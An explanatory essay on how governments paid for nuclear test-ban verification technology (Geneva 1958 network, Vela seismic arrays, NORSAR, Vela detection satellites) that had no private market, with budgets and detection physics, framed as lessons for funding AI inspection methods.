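# How governments funded arms control verification technology that had no commercial market, and what this implies for AI inspection

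## Why verification technology has had no private buyers

Arms control verification means gathering and judging evidence of whether a party is keeping an agreement. It relies on monitoring, the collection and processing of data from instruments such as seismometers, air samplers and satellites. Governments have paid for such instruments since the late 1950s, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests. They often paid for decades before a treaty took effect, and sometimes no treaty followed. Private customers bought many of the parts but had no use for the finished systems.

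A government considering paying for AI inspection is in a similar position. AI inspection methods are technical ways for an outsider to check claims about how someone used AI chips, or trained or ran a model. For example, a state might claim that a certain data centre trained no new model last year, and a rival would want better evidence than the state's word. Nuclear test monitoring offers the longest record for judging whether this kind of technology can mature if only governments want it.

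### From Bikini to the CTBT

Nuclear testing became a diplomatic problem on 1 March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific exceeded its predicted yield. *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Schmalberger, 1991) recounts that the fallout reached 236 Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died of radiation sickness. In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out how to police a test ban.

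The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped the yield of underground tests but entered into force only in 1990. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996, thirty-eight years after the Geneva meeting, and is still not in force.

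### The network that nobody built

The Geneva experts' conference ran from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with American, British, French and Canadian scientists on one side and Soviet, Czechoslovak, Polish and Romanian scientists on the other. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reconstructs the talks from the records and interviews with participants, and shows how much a verification system has to do.

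A system for monitoring nuclear tests must first detect that something happened. The delegates settled on four signals: pressure waves in air or water, the radio pulse from the explosion, radioactive debris, and seismic waves. The system must then identify the source, since lightning also makes radio pulses and earthquakes also shake the ground. Debris is the only incontrovertible proof of a nuclear explosion, but a deep underground test traps its debris in the rock and can be detected from afar only by its seismic waves.

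The Western scientists proposed using "first motion" to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the ground at every station should first move away from the source. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground first moves away from the source at some stations and toward it at others. The test works only if several stations get a clear signal (the Western side wanted five), and a small explosion gives a clear signal only nearby. Identifying smaller explosions therefore requires more stations.

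That choice led to very different networks. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 control posts to identify 90 percent of underground explosions of one kiloton, the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts. By a Western estimate, such a network would identify 90 percent of explosions at 20 kilotons, 50 percent at five kilotons and 5 percent at one kiloton. The two sides compromised on a threshold of about five kilotons, which required 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. At thirty specialists a post, the land stations alone would have employed around 5,000 people. Even with this network, the delegates expected that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year equivalent to about five kilotons would be indistinguishable from explosions, and inspectors would have to visit the sites.

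A test three years later showed how hard identification was. In December 1961 the United States set off a five-kiloton device, Gnome, in a salt bed in New Mexico, and stations as far away as Sweden, Finland and Japan detected it. Newspapers took this as good news for a test ban. But using the seismic signals alone, American scientists estimated a depth of 80 miles, when the true depth was 1,200 feet. If they had not already known what Gnome was, they would have taken it for an earthquake, because nobody thought anyone could set off an explosion that deep.

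Besides detecting and identifying a test, a verification system must produce evidence that convinces a government with good reason to doubt it. The Soviet scientists wanted to rely on existing seismic stations. The Western side refused, because a technician can reverse a seismograph's polarity by switching some wires, which makes a push look like a pull and can make an explosion pass for an earthquake. Scoville gives the same reason in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account of the conference that the CIA later released. Claims based on a state's own secret instruments were no more convincing. The Soviet delegation's leader, Yevgeny Fedorov, announced that his country had detected thirty-two American explosions in the Pacific that summer, though Washington had admitted to fourteen. The Americans had attempted thirty-two, but two had failed, so Western scientists concluded that the Soviet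 figure came from something other than detection, perhaps American radio traffic.

*The GSE Story* (Console 2025) notes that nobody built the Geneva network. Its seismic calculations rested on a single underground nuclear test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier shot of 1957. Within months, data from new American tests suggested that identification was harder than the experts had assumed, and the Americans had a theory that a large cavity could muffle an explosion. Soviet negotiators refused to reconsider the calculations. They also feared that the network's 15 to 20 posts on Soviet soil would serve as cover for espionage. In 1963 the three powers reached a treaty by excluding underground tests, and the network lost its purpose.

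Schmalberger quotes the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who called the network's design "grotesquely elaborate", scientifically untenable and likely to have cost billions of dollars, though the quotation doesn't break down that figure. Console is less critical. He compares the design with other networks and suggests that the posts could have monitored the whole world down to seismic magnitude 3 rather than 4, a tenfold difference in ground motion. If he is right, the network would have worked fairly well as a detector, and its problems were its price and the access it required.

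### Why firms do not pay

A company that offered to build the posts in 1958 would have struggled to find a paying customer. The knowledge that a secret test would probably be detected makes every state somewhat safer, including states that paid nothing, and one state's safety does not reduce another's. Economists call this a public good. If the system costs C and state i gains a benefit worth b_i, the world should build it whenever the sum of all the b_i exceeds C. But a seller can charge only those it can exclude, and it cannot exclude any state from this benefit. A single state will build the system alone only if its own b_i exceeds C, and in practice only superpowers have met that condition.

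However, a state can keep its data to itself even though it cannot keep the resulting security to itself, and neither side in Geneva would reveal what its own detection system could do. That private advantage helps to explain why the superpowers paid readily for national technical means, the satellites, sensors and other equipment that a state runs itself to watch other states. A shared system offers less of that advantage. The negotiators who followed the experts to Geneva looked to governments for the money. Under a draft text in the US State Department's *Telegram Supnu 121 From Geneva*, the states parties would cover the control organization's expenses, and a later special agreement would set each state's share.

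Demand also depends on diplomacy. A firm that had tooled up to supply control posts in 1958 would have lost its market in 1963 because of which environments that year's test ban treaty covered. Grave danger seems to increase demand but does not guarantee it. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than the rest. But the Biological Weapons Convention scored about 19 and the START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons about 59, and Wan and colleagues think the politics of the negotiations explain such outliers better than the weapons do. The exact numbers deserve little trust, because they depend on weights the team chose itself in a project that grew out of a two-day workshop, but the gap between those two treaties is wide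 enough that it would remain under somewhat different weights.

Schmalberger observes that governments can use disputes about verification to hide their unwillingness to conclude a treaty. A government that does not want a test ban, for example, can always ask for a better seismometer. To outsiders, this request looks the same as real demand, so a funder may deliver the instrument and find that the government still won't agree to a ban.

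Finally, the product has to satisfy two customers who distrust each other. The inspecting state worries about tampering, and the host worries about spying. In 1958 the Soviet side opposed collecting debris by aircraft for weeks. It agreed only on the condition that the host country's own planes would make any flights over its territory, along routes fixed in advance and with foreign observers aboard. The two sides then disagreed about who should do the verifying. The United States wanted an international staff that favoured neither party, while the Soviet Union wanted each party to check the other and to keep control of operations on its own soil. Unlike an ordinary supplier, who can improve a product and offer the new version for sale, a supplier of verification equipment may need a new round of negotiation before anyone can install the improvement.

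### What "no commercial market" means

A verification technology has no commercial market when the only customers for the complete system are governments or one organization that they fund, which makes it a single-buyer market. The complete system has to put a sensor in the right place, produce data that nobody can alter unnoticed, and lead to a finding that the parties will accept. Private firms may still build every part of it under contract.

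The components of verification systems often sell well in other markets. Universities buy seismometers, almost everyone buys computers, and commercial satellites use many of the same parts as military ones. In August 1962 the Swedish delegate Alva Myrdal proposed building a test-ban system from stations that already existed for other purposes. Jacobson and Stein report that her delegation had counted about 800 seismic stations around the world and 7,800 land stations making weather observations. Using them would cost far less than building a new network. Myrdal also doubted that good scientists would want to work at stations whose only purpose was to police a treaty.

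The American and British governments agreed to use existing seismic stations but also wanted new ones, suitably spaced on seismically quiet ground, with modern equipment and an international observer to check that the data came through complete. These additions turn a collection of seismometers into a verification system, but no university or weather service had a reason to pay for them.

Commercial technology can therefore lower the cost of verification without creating a market for it. In the US National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021), an expert committee urged the government to search the commercial sector for developments that verification could use, but still treated government budgets as the deciding factor in whether an instrument is deployed.

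### Four stages, and who pays for each

A verification instrument goes through four stages. In research, scientists find a physical effect and show that it carries the information they need. In the prototype stage, engineers build a working instrument and test it outside the laboratory. In deployment, its users operate it under real conditions and within the rules of an agreement. Sustainment means keeping it running afterwards, which requires staff, calibration, spare parts and eventually a replacement.

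Most technologies that never reach use stall between prototype and deployment, a stretch that people in the field call the "Valley of Death". The US Government Accountability Office examined 91 government projects in 2017. Only 33 of the technologies reached an end user, and users deployed 17. Some of the others were too immature, some had no identified end user yet, and some met a future need that no agency was ready to pay for. The last group are not clearly failures, since a government may sensibly want an instrument ready before a treaty requires it, but they show that good research does not guarantee a customer.

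Splitting the budget between agencies makes the gap worse. The largest American funder is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Its spending in this field rose from $438 million in 2017 to $543 million in 2020, a National Academies committee found, though not all of that went to developing technology. The NNSA office that funds most early work rarely supports a project beyond the first laboratory versions, and expects the eventual user to finance the rest. But one such user, the Air Force centre that monitors foreign nuclear tests, has little research money of its own. NNSA officials told the committee that if the Defense Department's budget process drops a requirement, the technology goes no further, even after years of NNSA work.

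Equipment for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, moves from prototype to use more easily. Like the Air Force, the IAEA is not a commercial customer, but its inspection work is permanent, with comprehensive agreements in force in 175 states as of mid-2020. A separate NNSA office brings prototypes up to a standard the IAEA can accept. The committee judged this arrangement more successful, though it gave no separate success rates to support the comparison. Its explanation, which is plausible, is that there is a budget for turning prototypes into finished equipment and a user ready to take it.

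Sustainment gets the least attention of the four, and IAEA officials told the committee that they were having difficulty keeping their equipment running over the long term. In an ordinary industry, thousands of customers share the cost of spare parts and of developing the next model. A single buyer has to cover that cost alone and also retain the specialists. The committee noted that 40 percent of NNSA's workforce would be eligible to retire by 2023, and that the laboratories were competing for data scientists with private companies that could pay far more.

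## American seismic research after 1959

On 5 January 1959 the American delegate to the test-ban talks, James Wadsworth, told his Soviet counterpart that the Geneva network would perform much worse than the experts had promised. The United States had set off underground shots in Nevada the previous October, and the results suggested that ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes as the experts had estimated could be mistaken for an explosion of a given yield. The network would identify 90 percent of events only from about 20 kilotons upward, rather than from the experts' figure of five. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, note that only two of the eight underground shots gave data good enough to judge a network by, which was only slightly better than the single shot the experts had relied on.

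President Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, asked a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner to look for ways to improve seismic detection. Its members included the seismologists Frank Press, Jack Oliver and Carl Romney and the nuclear physicist Hans Bethe. In March 1959 the panel recommended 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10, and unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions, which it expected to identify 98 percent of one-kiloton events. In *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, Berkner, Benioff and colleagues also urged that existing stations around the world get new instruments within a year "even if it must be done unilaterally by the U.S." The State Department's *Memorandum for Killian* lists a programme of fundamental research first among the panel's main recommendations.

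The panel proposed budgets of about $18 million a year, plus $12 million in each of two years for chemical and nuclear explosions. Before 1960, pure seismology in the United States was a small academic field that received about $0.7 million a year in national support. The government agreed to multiply that budget about twenty-five times.

The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) dates the programme from 2 September 1959, when the Defense Department assigned the work to its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Within weeks ARPA was giving the Air Force money for research. The project, Vela, had a seismic branch (Vela Uniform), a branch for other ground-based instruments (Vela Sierra) and a satellite branch (Vela Hotel).

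The research program's stated aim was to improve national capabilities for detecting and identifying foreign nuclear explosions. The United States had a reason to fund this work whether or not it signed a test ban, because it wanted to know what the Soviet Union was testing. That interest continued after the 1963 treaty.

### How a network identifies an explosion

Seismic monitoring starts with the P wave, a pulse of compression that travels through the deep Earth much as sound travels through air. It is the fastest seismic wave, so it reaches a distant station first. A station can detect it only if it rises above the background noise caused by the ground's constant motion. The wave weakens out to about 1,000 kilometres and almost vanishes between 1,000 and 2,000, where a layer of the upper mantle that slows seismic waves spreads its energy apart. Beyond that distance, it grows stronger again.

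Analysts next must work out which signals at different stations came from the same event, a step seismologists call association. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as those from the Rainier shot. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that stations had detected Rainier out to only 400 kilometres. After an outcry from scientists, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording from Alaska. But as Richards and Zavales point out, the same Alaskan record contains many signals of similar size within 24 hours, so on its own it is weak evidence that the station detected Rainier.

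Once the analysts have a set of matching signals, they can locate the source from the arrival times. For each station i,

t_i = t_0 + T(d_i, h)

where t_i is the time at which the wave arrived, t_0 the time of the event, and T the travel time for a source at distance d_i and depth h, which seismologists take from tables. The unknowns are latitude, longitude, depth and t_0, so the calculation needs at least four arrivals. Any further ones help to expose errors.

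For many events, location alone is enough to rule out a nuclear explosion. Nobody can drill a shaft 100 kilometres deep, so anything at that depth is an earthquake. In February 1960 the Soviet delegation proposed exempting any event deeper than 60 kilometres from inspection. The idea was sound, but it depended on accurate depths. American scientists later calculated a depth for the Gnome nuclear explosion that was so wrong that the Soviet rule would have exempted it from inspection.

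The last step is discrimination, telling an explosion from an earthquake. Until 1963 negotiators and their advisers considered almost nothing except the P wave and the direction of its first motion, which noise easily obscures. A more dependable method compares two kinds of wave. Besides P waves, a shallow event produces surface waves, which travel along the outside of the Earth and take about 20 seconds for each cycle, against about one second for a P wave. Each kind has its own magnitude scale:

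Body-wave magnitude: m_b = log10(A/T) + Q

Surface-wave magnitude: M_s = log10(A/T) + 1.66 log10(D) + 3.3

Here A is the ground motion in micrometres and T is the period of the wave in seconds (not the travel time in the earlier equation). Q corrects for distance and depth, and D is the distance in degrees of arc. Each unit of magnitude means a tenfold difference in ground motion.

An earthquake and an explosion that both have a body-wave magnitude of 5.0 can't be told apart by the size of their P waves. At a station 60 degrees away, or about 6,700 kilometres, each P wave moves the ground by about 16 nanometres, if Q, the correction for distance and depth, is about 6.8. But a typical earthquake of that size might have a surface-wave magnitude of 4.7 and a typical explosion 3.7, in which case the surface waves move the ground by about 560 nanometres for the earthquake and 56 for the explosion.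 An explosion is small and brief, so it puts most of its energy into short waves, while an earthquake involves a larger area of rock slipping for longer and makes stronger long waves. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that grew out of Vela Uniform, calls the ratio of long-period to short-period energy an effective discriminant.

The method fails when the surface waves are too weak to measure. If an explosion of body-wave magnitude 4.0 had the same one-unit deficit, its surface wave would move the ground at that station by only about 6 nanometres, which ordinary noise can hide.

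Seismologists also have to convert magnitude into yield, and the early American figures for this were badly wrong. Romney, the Air Force's seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the number was about zero. Romney had assumed that about 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occurred worldwide each year, but the modern figure is about 7,500. He had also underestimated what a global network could detect.

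He had also used a formula that underestimated the magnitude of explosions. In 1960 the United States proposed a ban on underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 19 kilotons. Later data showed that an explosion of about 10 kilotons would produce that magnitude in Nevada, and one of only 2.5 kilotons would produce it at the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan. A Soviet experiment hinted at this in March 1960. Engineers fired 660 tons of TNT in an underground chamber in Kirgizia, and the Soviet side reported that the seismic waves matched those of a five-kiloton shot under Rainier's conditions. The American physicist Albert Latter refused to believe the report without confirmatory details. Richards and Zavales would now expect both the TNT explosion and the five-kiloton shot to have a magnitude of around 4.5.

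By one account, seismologists could monitor underground tests by the late 1960s as well as the United States had demanded in 1963, without the monitoring network proposed at Geneva. Developing this capability took less than ten years of serious funding. The comprehensive test ban treaty it could have helped verify opened for signature almost thirty years later.

### Stations, arrays and landowners

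Vela Uniform's most widely useful purchase, and one of its simplest, was the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey installed about 125 stations in more than 60 countries, all recording continuously on photographic paper in the same format. Before then, a seismologist who wanted to compare records had to gather them from institutions that used different instruments and rarely let records leave the building.

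Single stations were not good enough for weak signals, however. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna explain in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* why ARPA turned to arrays, groups of seismometers spread over an area and wired to a central site. A P wave from a distant source crosses the sensors in a predictable order. A computer shifts each recording in time so that the pulses line up, then adds the recordings. With N sensors, the signal becomes N times as large, but the noise differs between sensors and partly cancels, so it grows only by a factor of the square root of N. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves by the same factor. By trying different time shifts, the operators can also find the direction the wave came from.

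By this calculation, the Berkner panel's increase from 10 to 100 sensors would improve the ratio about 3.2 times, or half a magnitude unit. ARPA first planned seven small arrays in the United States, though Ringdal and colleagues count five. The first, at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, seemed able to detect magnitude 4 events more than 2,000 miles away, but could not reliably identify explosions below about five kilotons.

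ARPA then built the Large Aperture Seismic Array (LASA) in Montana, which began operating in 1965 with 525 sensors across 200 kilometres. Under the square-root rule, that many sensors improve the signal-to-noise ratio about 23 times, or by 1.4 magnitude units. In 1967, a committee of Nordic scientists considering a similar array estimated a gain of up to 1.5 units over a single seismometer. ARPA's planners assumed that a few arrays of this size could monitor the whole globe.

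The second large array was built in Norway, where the geology favours the detection of seismic signals from the Soviet Union. Under a June 1968 agreement, ARPA paid to build and run it while Norwegian institutions did the work. The array had 22 clusters of sensors across 110 kilometres, and the builders needed agreements with 750 landowners before burying hundreds of kilometres of cable. About 100 IBM employees in Washington wrote the software. The Norwegian defence research establishment received 41 million kroner, mostly for roads, trenches, cables and vaults. That figure understates the cost because the United States supplied the seismometers and computers separately. The array was complete on 1 July 1970, and NORSAR, the institute created to run it, opened the same day.

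The American and Norwegian governments wanted other countries to trust the seismic data, so the agreement let anyone share them and the planners put the data centre outside the defence establishment's fence. But the arrangement left the Norwegians with one paying customer, ARPA. In April 1976, after the array had been in full operation for about five years, ARPA told them that it would shrink the array because it now preferred a worldwide network of single stations.

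NORSAR's staff responded by working with American scientists on a much smaller array that recorded high frequencies from events within 3,000 kilometres. It opened in 1985 under the name NORESS. Ringdal and colleagues call it a game changer. They all worked at NORSAR and are hardly neutral, but other countries copied the design, which supports their claim. Vela's managers had started with small arrays, moved to enormous ones and then given those up. The design that lasted came about twenty-five years after the programme began.

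Limited political access partly explains the delay. Between 1963 and the 1990s, the superpowers mostly had to monitor each other's tests from outside, so researchers concentrated on signals that had travelled more than 2,000 kilometres. Signals were stronger closer to the test sites, but studying them became urgent only when negotiators began to expect monitoring stations inside the testing countries.

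### Small and muffled explosions

In early 1959 Latter proposed a theory that could have made seismic detection of underground tests unworkable. If a tester fires a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the pressure on the walls stays too low to crush or permanently deform the rock, so much less energy escapes as seismic waves. Latter calculated that this "decoupling" could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* reported that the panel considered the design of the shot chamber the most promising way to hide a test. The panel expected a smaller effect than Latter did, and thought that a cheater could probably make the yield look about ten times smaller.

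When Bethe and Latter presented the theory in Geneva, the Soviet delegates were outraged and asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to break it. They eventually accepted the theory but denied that anyone could put it into practice. Britain had already fired small charges of TNT in cavities, and the results seemed to support Latter. In 1960 the American Project Cowboy repeated the exercise with a series of chemical explosions, which confirmed the effect but found a factor below 300. Other studies found that engineers already knew how to make suitable cavities by dissolving the salt in salt domes with water.

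Nuclear shots were harder to arrange. The Soviet side worried that the United States would use research explosions to develop weapons, and the Defense Department did plan to attach weapons experiments to them. With no agreement on safeguards, the United States postponed the shots. John De Noyer, who managed Vela work at ARPA and favoured a test ban, pushed for a proper experiment on decoupling, according to the American Institute of Physics. In 1964 the United States fired Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton device, in a Mississippi salt dome. In 1966 it fired Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton device, in the cavity that Salmon had left. The cavity reduced the seismic signal by a factor of about 70.

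Muffling an explosion by a factor of 70 lowers its magnitude by 1.85 units. In the hard rock of the Soviet test site, the later formula gives a one-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 4.45, or about 2.6 if fully muffled. The best global network under discussion in the mid-1990s would have missed the muffled explosion, because it could reliably detect events only down to about 3 or 3.5 in much of Eurasia and North America. A fully muffled ten-kiloton explosion would have a magnitude of about 3.35, at the edge of what the network could detect, and would need a cavity with roughly ten times the volume. These estimates are rough and combine figures for salt and hard rock. Still, the research narrowed the danger from very large secret tests to small ones, and only by states that could excavate a big cavity unnoticed. Seismology has not eliminated that remaining danger.

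### What the programme cost

Early cost estimates varied widely. In May 1960 Secretary of State Christian Herter was horrified to learn that a Defense Department study put the cost of 21 control posts in the Soviet Union at $1 billion to $5 billion. The estimate included large American-built airfields and the hire of icebreakers. The government rejected the study as inflated within weeks.

The research money is easier to follow, although the published totals, all in the dollars of the time, measure different things. Bates (1961), in *Vela Uniform*, described a programme that had spent $10 million in its first fiscal year and was by then spending at a rate of $66 million, which made it the largest earth-science project in the United States. President Eisenhower had announced a major expansion in May 1960, hoping for much better detection within two years.

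| Period | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fiscal year | $10 million | All of Vela Uniform | Bates |
| Second fiscal year | $66 million (annual rate) | All of Vela Uniform, including test explosions | Bates |
| Before 1970 | $202 million | Seismology, including building and running arrays and the standardized network | National Research Council |
| By 1970 | about $450 million | Vela Uniform, with no breakdown | Ringdal and colleagues |
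| 1970 to 1987 | $262 million | ARPA's basic seismic research and array development, without Air Force operations | National Research Council |

The $66 million was an annual rate of spending in an unusual year, and it included prototype stations and explosions. At that rate, spending over the 1960s would have passed $600 million, well above either estimate for the decade. The $202 million is probably the best figure for seismology itself, because it averages about $20 million a year, close to the $18 million that the Berkner panel proposed, and Richards and Zavales say that the government spent at the recommended level.

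It is less clear what the $450 million covers. It probably includes the cost of explosions and other expenses that the smaller total leaves out, and it may include parts of Vela beyond the seismic branch. The State Department's *Table Comparing FY 1964 Effort and Proposed Program for FY 1965* lists $51 million for ARPA's research on test detection in 1964 and a proposed $62 million for 1965, without separating seismology from satellites. Sums of that size over a decade would come close to $450 million.

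From 1970 there is a yearly series for ARPA's seismic research, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Budget | Year | Budget | Year | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 31 | 1976 | 12 | 1982 | 18 |
| 1971 | 20 | 1977 | 11 | 1983 | 18 |
| 1972 | 19 | 1978 | 9 | 1984 | 14 |
| 1973 | 12 | 1979 | 8 | 1985 | 14 |
| 1974 | 10 | 1980 | 11 | 1986 | 15 |
| 1975 | 9 | 1981 | 15 | 1987 | 16 |

ARPA's seismology budget fell by almost three-quarters in nine years and then more than doubled in three. Some of the early fall was natural, since the Norwegian array was complete by mid-1970. Vela's seismic work was still active after the mid-1960s, when LASA had only just opened, and in 1970 ARPA was still spending more on seismology than in any later year of the series. *DARPA*, a history of the agency for its sixtieth anniversary, therefore puts the end of this work too early when it describes Vela as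 more or less finished by the mid-1960s, at a time of cutbacks across the Defense Department.

### Universities and their changing sponsors

ARPA's seismic budget shrank in the 1970s, but the cuts fell mainly on hardware. Universities received around $6 million a year until 1983, which would have been a fifth of the budget in 1970 and three-quarters of it in 1979. They lost ground later, when the total was higher, because ARPA was putting a growing share into regional arrays and a computer centre that became the prototype for the test-ban treaty's international data centre. A sponsor that wants a working system will eventually spend its money on engineers and software, and basic research can then shrink even if the programme as a whole is well funded.

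In 1990 Congress tried to correct this by moving money from ARPA to the Air Force's basic research office for a university programme. From 1993 to 1996 the office awarded $3.3 million a year. Other scientists reviewed the proposals, while ARPA and the Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests checked that they were relevant. But the programme had budget trouble every year. The National Research Council reports that many leading seismologists chose to stay out, which is understandable because doctoral students need several years of support. The programme still awarded 57 grants and contracts and brought some universities back into the field.

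The second funding channel was an Air Force laboratory, which in 1995 had a budget of $11.3 million from seven sources. The Department of Energy contributed the most, $3.67 million, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency the least, $0.15 million. Together the two channels gave universities and some contractors about $12 million a year for basic and applied research.

Funding for outside researchers fell by about a quarter in 1997, the first budget year after the CTBT opened for signature, because the Department of Energy had almost ended its outside funding. The Defense Department merged its programmes into a new office with $29.1 million for that year, of which $20.3 million was for developing data-centre systems and $8.8 million was for outside research, including $7.1 million for seismology. The Department of Energy still had $69.6 million for test-ban research, mostly for satellites.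 It gave its own national laboratories $11.6 million for seismic methods, more than the Defense Department offered to all outside seismologists.

A panel of the National Academies judged that funding for basic research was too small for the need and called for an increase. Panels of scientists usually favor more research funding, but the timing supports this panel's judgment. The United States had just signed a treaty that would require it to recognize much smaller explosions, at closer range and in regions that seismologists had hardly studied. Officials had moved money to the finished system just as the number of research questions was growing.

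### What seismology gained

In 1958 only a few dozen institutions worldwide practised seismology, mostly with paper records that covered a narrow range of frequencies. Instruments could not record strong and weak signals on the same sheet. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences later wrote that Vela Uniform had "spurred and underwritten" much of the field's rapid growth. The committee also credited the general expansion of science after the war and the search for oil.

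The standardized network had the largest effect. The Berkner panel had asked for better instruments at ordinary stations because detecting explosions required them, but the instruments also recorded earthquakes and gave earth scientists their first global set of comparable records. These records gave important support to plate tectonics, the theory that transformed geology in the 1960s.

The commercial benefits were by-products of the monitoring research. NORSAR used its methods to help companies look for oil and gas, and to assess the earthquake risk to nuclear power plants, large dams and offshore platforms. These customers paid for expertise but had no reason to buy an array for watching Soviet test sites. Government money still funds the monitoring research. The US Defense Department recently gave SMU, a university in Dallas, $18 million, the largest research grant in the university's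 history, to study seismic and acoustic signals from nuclear tests and other events.

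## Satellites that detect nuclear explosions

Seismometers cannot detect a bomb that goes off in space. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing late in 1958, they had only each other's word, and officials in Washington worried that tests might continue out of sight. A panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky considered explosions between 50 kilometres and 300 million kilometres away, twice the distance to the Sun, and concluded that detecting them by satellite was feasible.

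In April 1959 Killian, the president's science adviser, and the heads of the agencies involved agreed that the Defense Department would take charge. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons laboratories, would provide expertise on nuclear explosions. The Defense Department gave the job to ARPA, which ran the satellite programme, Vela Hotel, alongside its seismic research.

In 1961 and 1962 the Commission tested its detectors on Discoverer satellites, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Satellite Systems*. Discoverer was the public cover for the first American photographic spy satellites. The Air Force signed a contract for dedicated spacecraft, called Vela, in November 1961, and the first pair launched on 16 October 1963, six days after the Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect. The United States could launch so soon only because it had started funding the work four years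 earlier, without knowing whether there would be a treaty or what it would cover.

### Detecting explosions in space

The vacuum of space does not absorb the X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons from a nuclear explosion, so they can reach a satellite directly. The Vela satellites orbited about 110,000 kilometres up. From there, a single satellite could view nearly half the Earth's surface and most of outer space (Conner, 1977, *Detection of Nuclear Explosions from Satellites and Space Physics Research*). The satellite paired with it, on the far side of the Earth, covered most of the rest.

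The sensors were fairly simple. *Some Contributions of the Vela Satellite Program in Space Research* (Axtelle and Potter, 1965) describes an X-ray detector made from thin layers of caesium iodide, a crystal that gives off light when radiation strikes it. A photomultiplier tube turned the light into an electrical pulse. Gamma rays mostly pass through such thin layers, so the gamma detector used a thicker piece of the crystal, wrapped in lead. To detect neutrons, the designers surrounded tubes of helium-3 gas with eight pounds of polyethylene. The plastic slows the neutrons, which makes the gas much more likely to absorb them and register a count.

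Electrons and protons from the Sun and the Earth's radiation belts also set off the X-ray and gamma detectors. To guard against false alarms, the designers put X-ray detectors at the corners of the twenty-sided satellite, so that at least four would face any explosion within range, and added circuits to detect simultaneous signals. Other instruments measured the charged particles so that analysts could subtract their effect.

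### Why the flash has two peaks

These detectors are little use for an explosion low in the atmosphere, because the air absorbs the X-rays within a few metres, but a satellite can still detect the light. The fourth Vela pair, launched in April 1967, was the first to carry bhangmeters, which are optical sensors pointed at the Earth. For the treaty's first three and a half years, the satellites therefore could not check for tests deep in the atmosphere, and the United States had to rely on other instruments.

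Barasch (1979), in *Light Flash Produced by an Atmospheric Nuclear Explosion*, explains the signal that a bhangmeter looks for. Within a microsecond, the explosion heats the bomb's own materials to about ten million degrees. Radiation from the bomb then heats the nearest air to about a million degrees, and the hot air drives a shock wave outward. The front of the shock glows intensely, but visible light from inside cannot pass through it, so a distant observer sees only the surface. The light the fireball gives off is

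P = B × A

where P is the optical power, B the brightness of each square metre of surface and A the surface area.

At first the fireball's area grows faster than its surface brightness falls, so its total light rises to a peak. But the shock front keeps sweeping up cold air and soon cools so quickly that the light fades. As it cools further, the front becomes transparent. Light from the much hotter interior then escapes, and the fireball brightens again until the interior cools too.

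In a 19-kiloton test in Nevada in 1952, the light first peaked after 0.3 milliseconds, fell to a minimum after 12 and peaked again after about 130. The fireball was 50 metres across near the first peak and 200 metres across at the minimum. Its surface grew sixteenfold while its total light fell, so each square metre dimmed by a factor of more than 16. The second peak lasted about a hundred times longer than the first and contained about 99 percent of the light energy.

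The shape of the curve hardly depends on the bomb's design, because the fireball soon contains far more air than bomb material. Larger explosions reach the minimum and the second peak later, so analysts can estimate the yield from the timing without knowing how much light the clouds blocked.

Lightning is the obvious candidate for a false alarm. Barasch calculated that a one-kiloton explosion radiates about a trillion joules in half a second, with a peak power more than ten times the total electrical generating capacity of the United States at the time. He then imagined the lightning that would most resemble a nuclear flash, an ordinary stroke followed by a rare "superbolt" lasting far longer than any on record. Its peak power would still be about 400 times too low. He knew of natural or artificial sources that matched either the power or the duration of the nuclear flash, but none that matched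 both.

A bhangmeter measures the total light from the Earth's disc rather than taking pictures, and a fully sunlit Earth can be more than 10,000 times brighter than the explosion it is meant to detect. Higbie and Blocker's *Detecting Nuclear Detonations with GPS* explains that the electronics suppress the slowly changing sunlight and start recording only when a fast signal passes a set level. Lightning, glints off water and stray particles still trigger the sensor, and the system has to reject them.

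### Who built the Vela satellites

ARPA had overall responsibility for Vela. The Air Force hired the company that became TRW to build the spacecraft, then launched and tracked them. Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons and so knew what radiation they emit, made the X-ray, gamma and neutron detectors. Sandia, another weapons laboratory, built the electronics that processed the detectors' signals and later the optical sensors.

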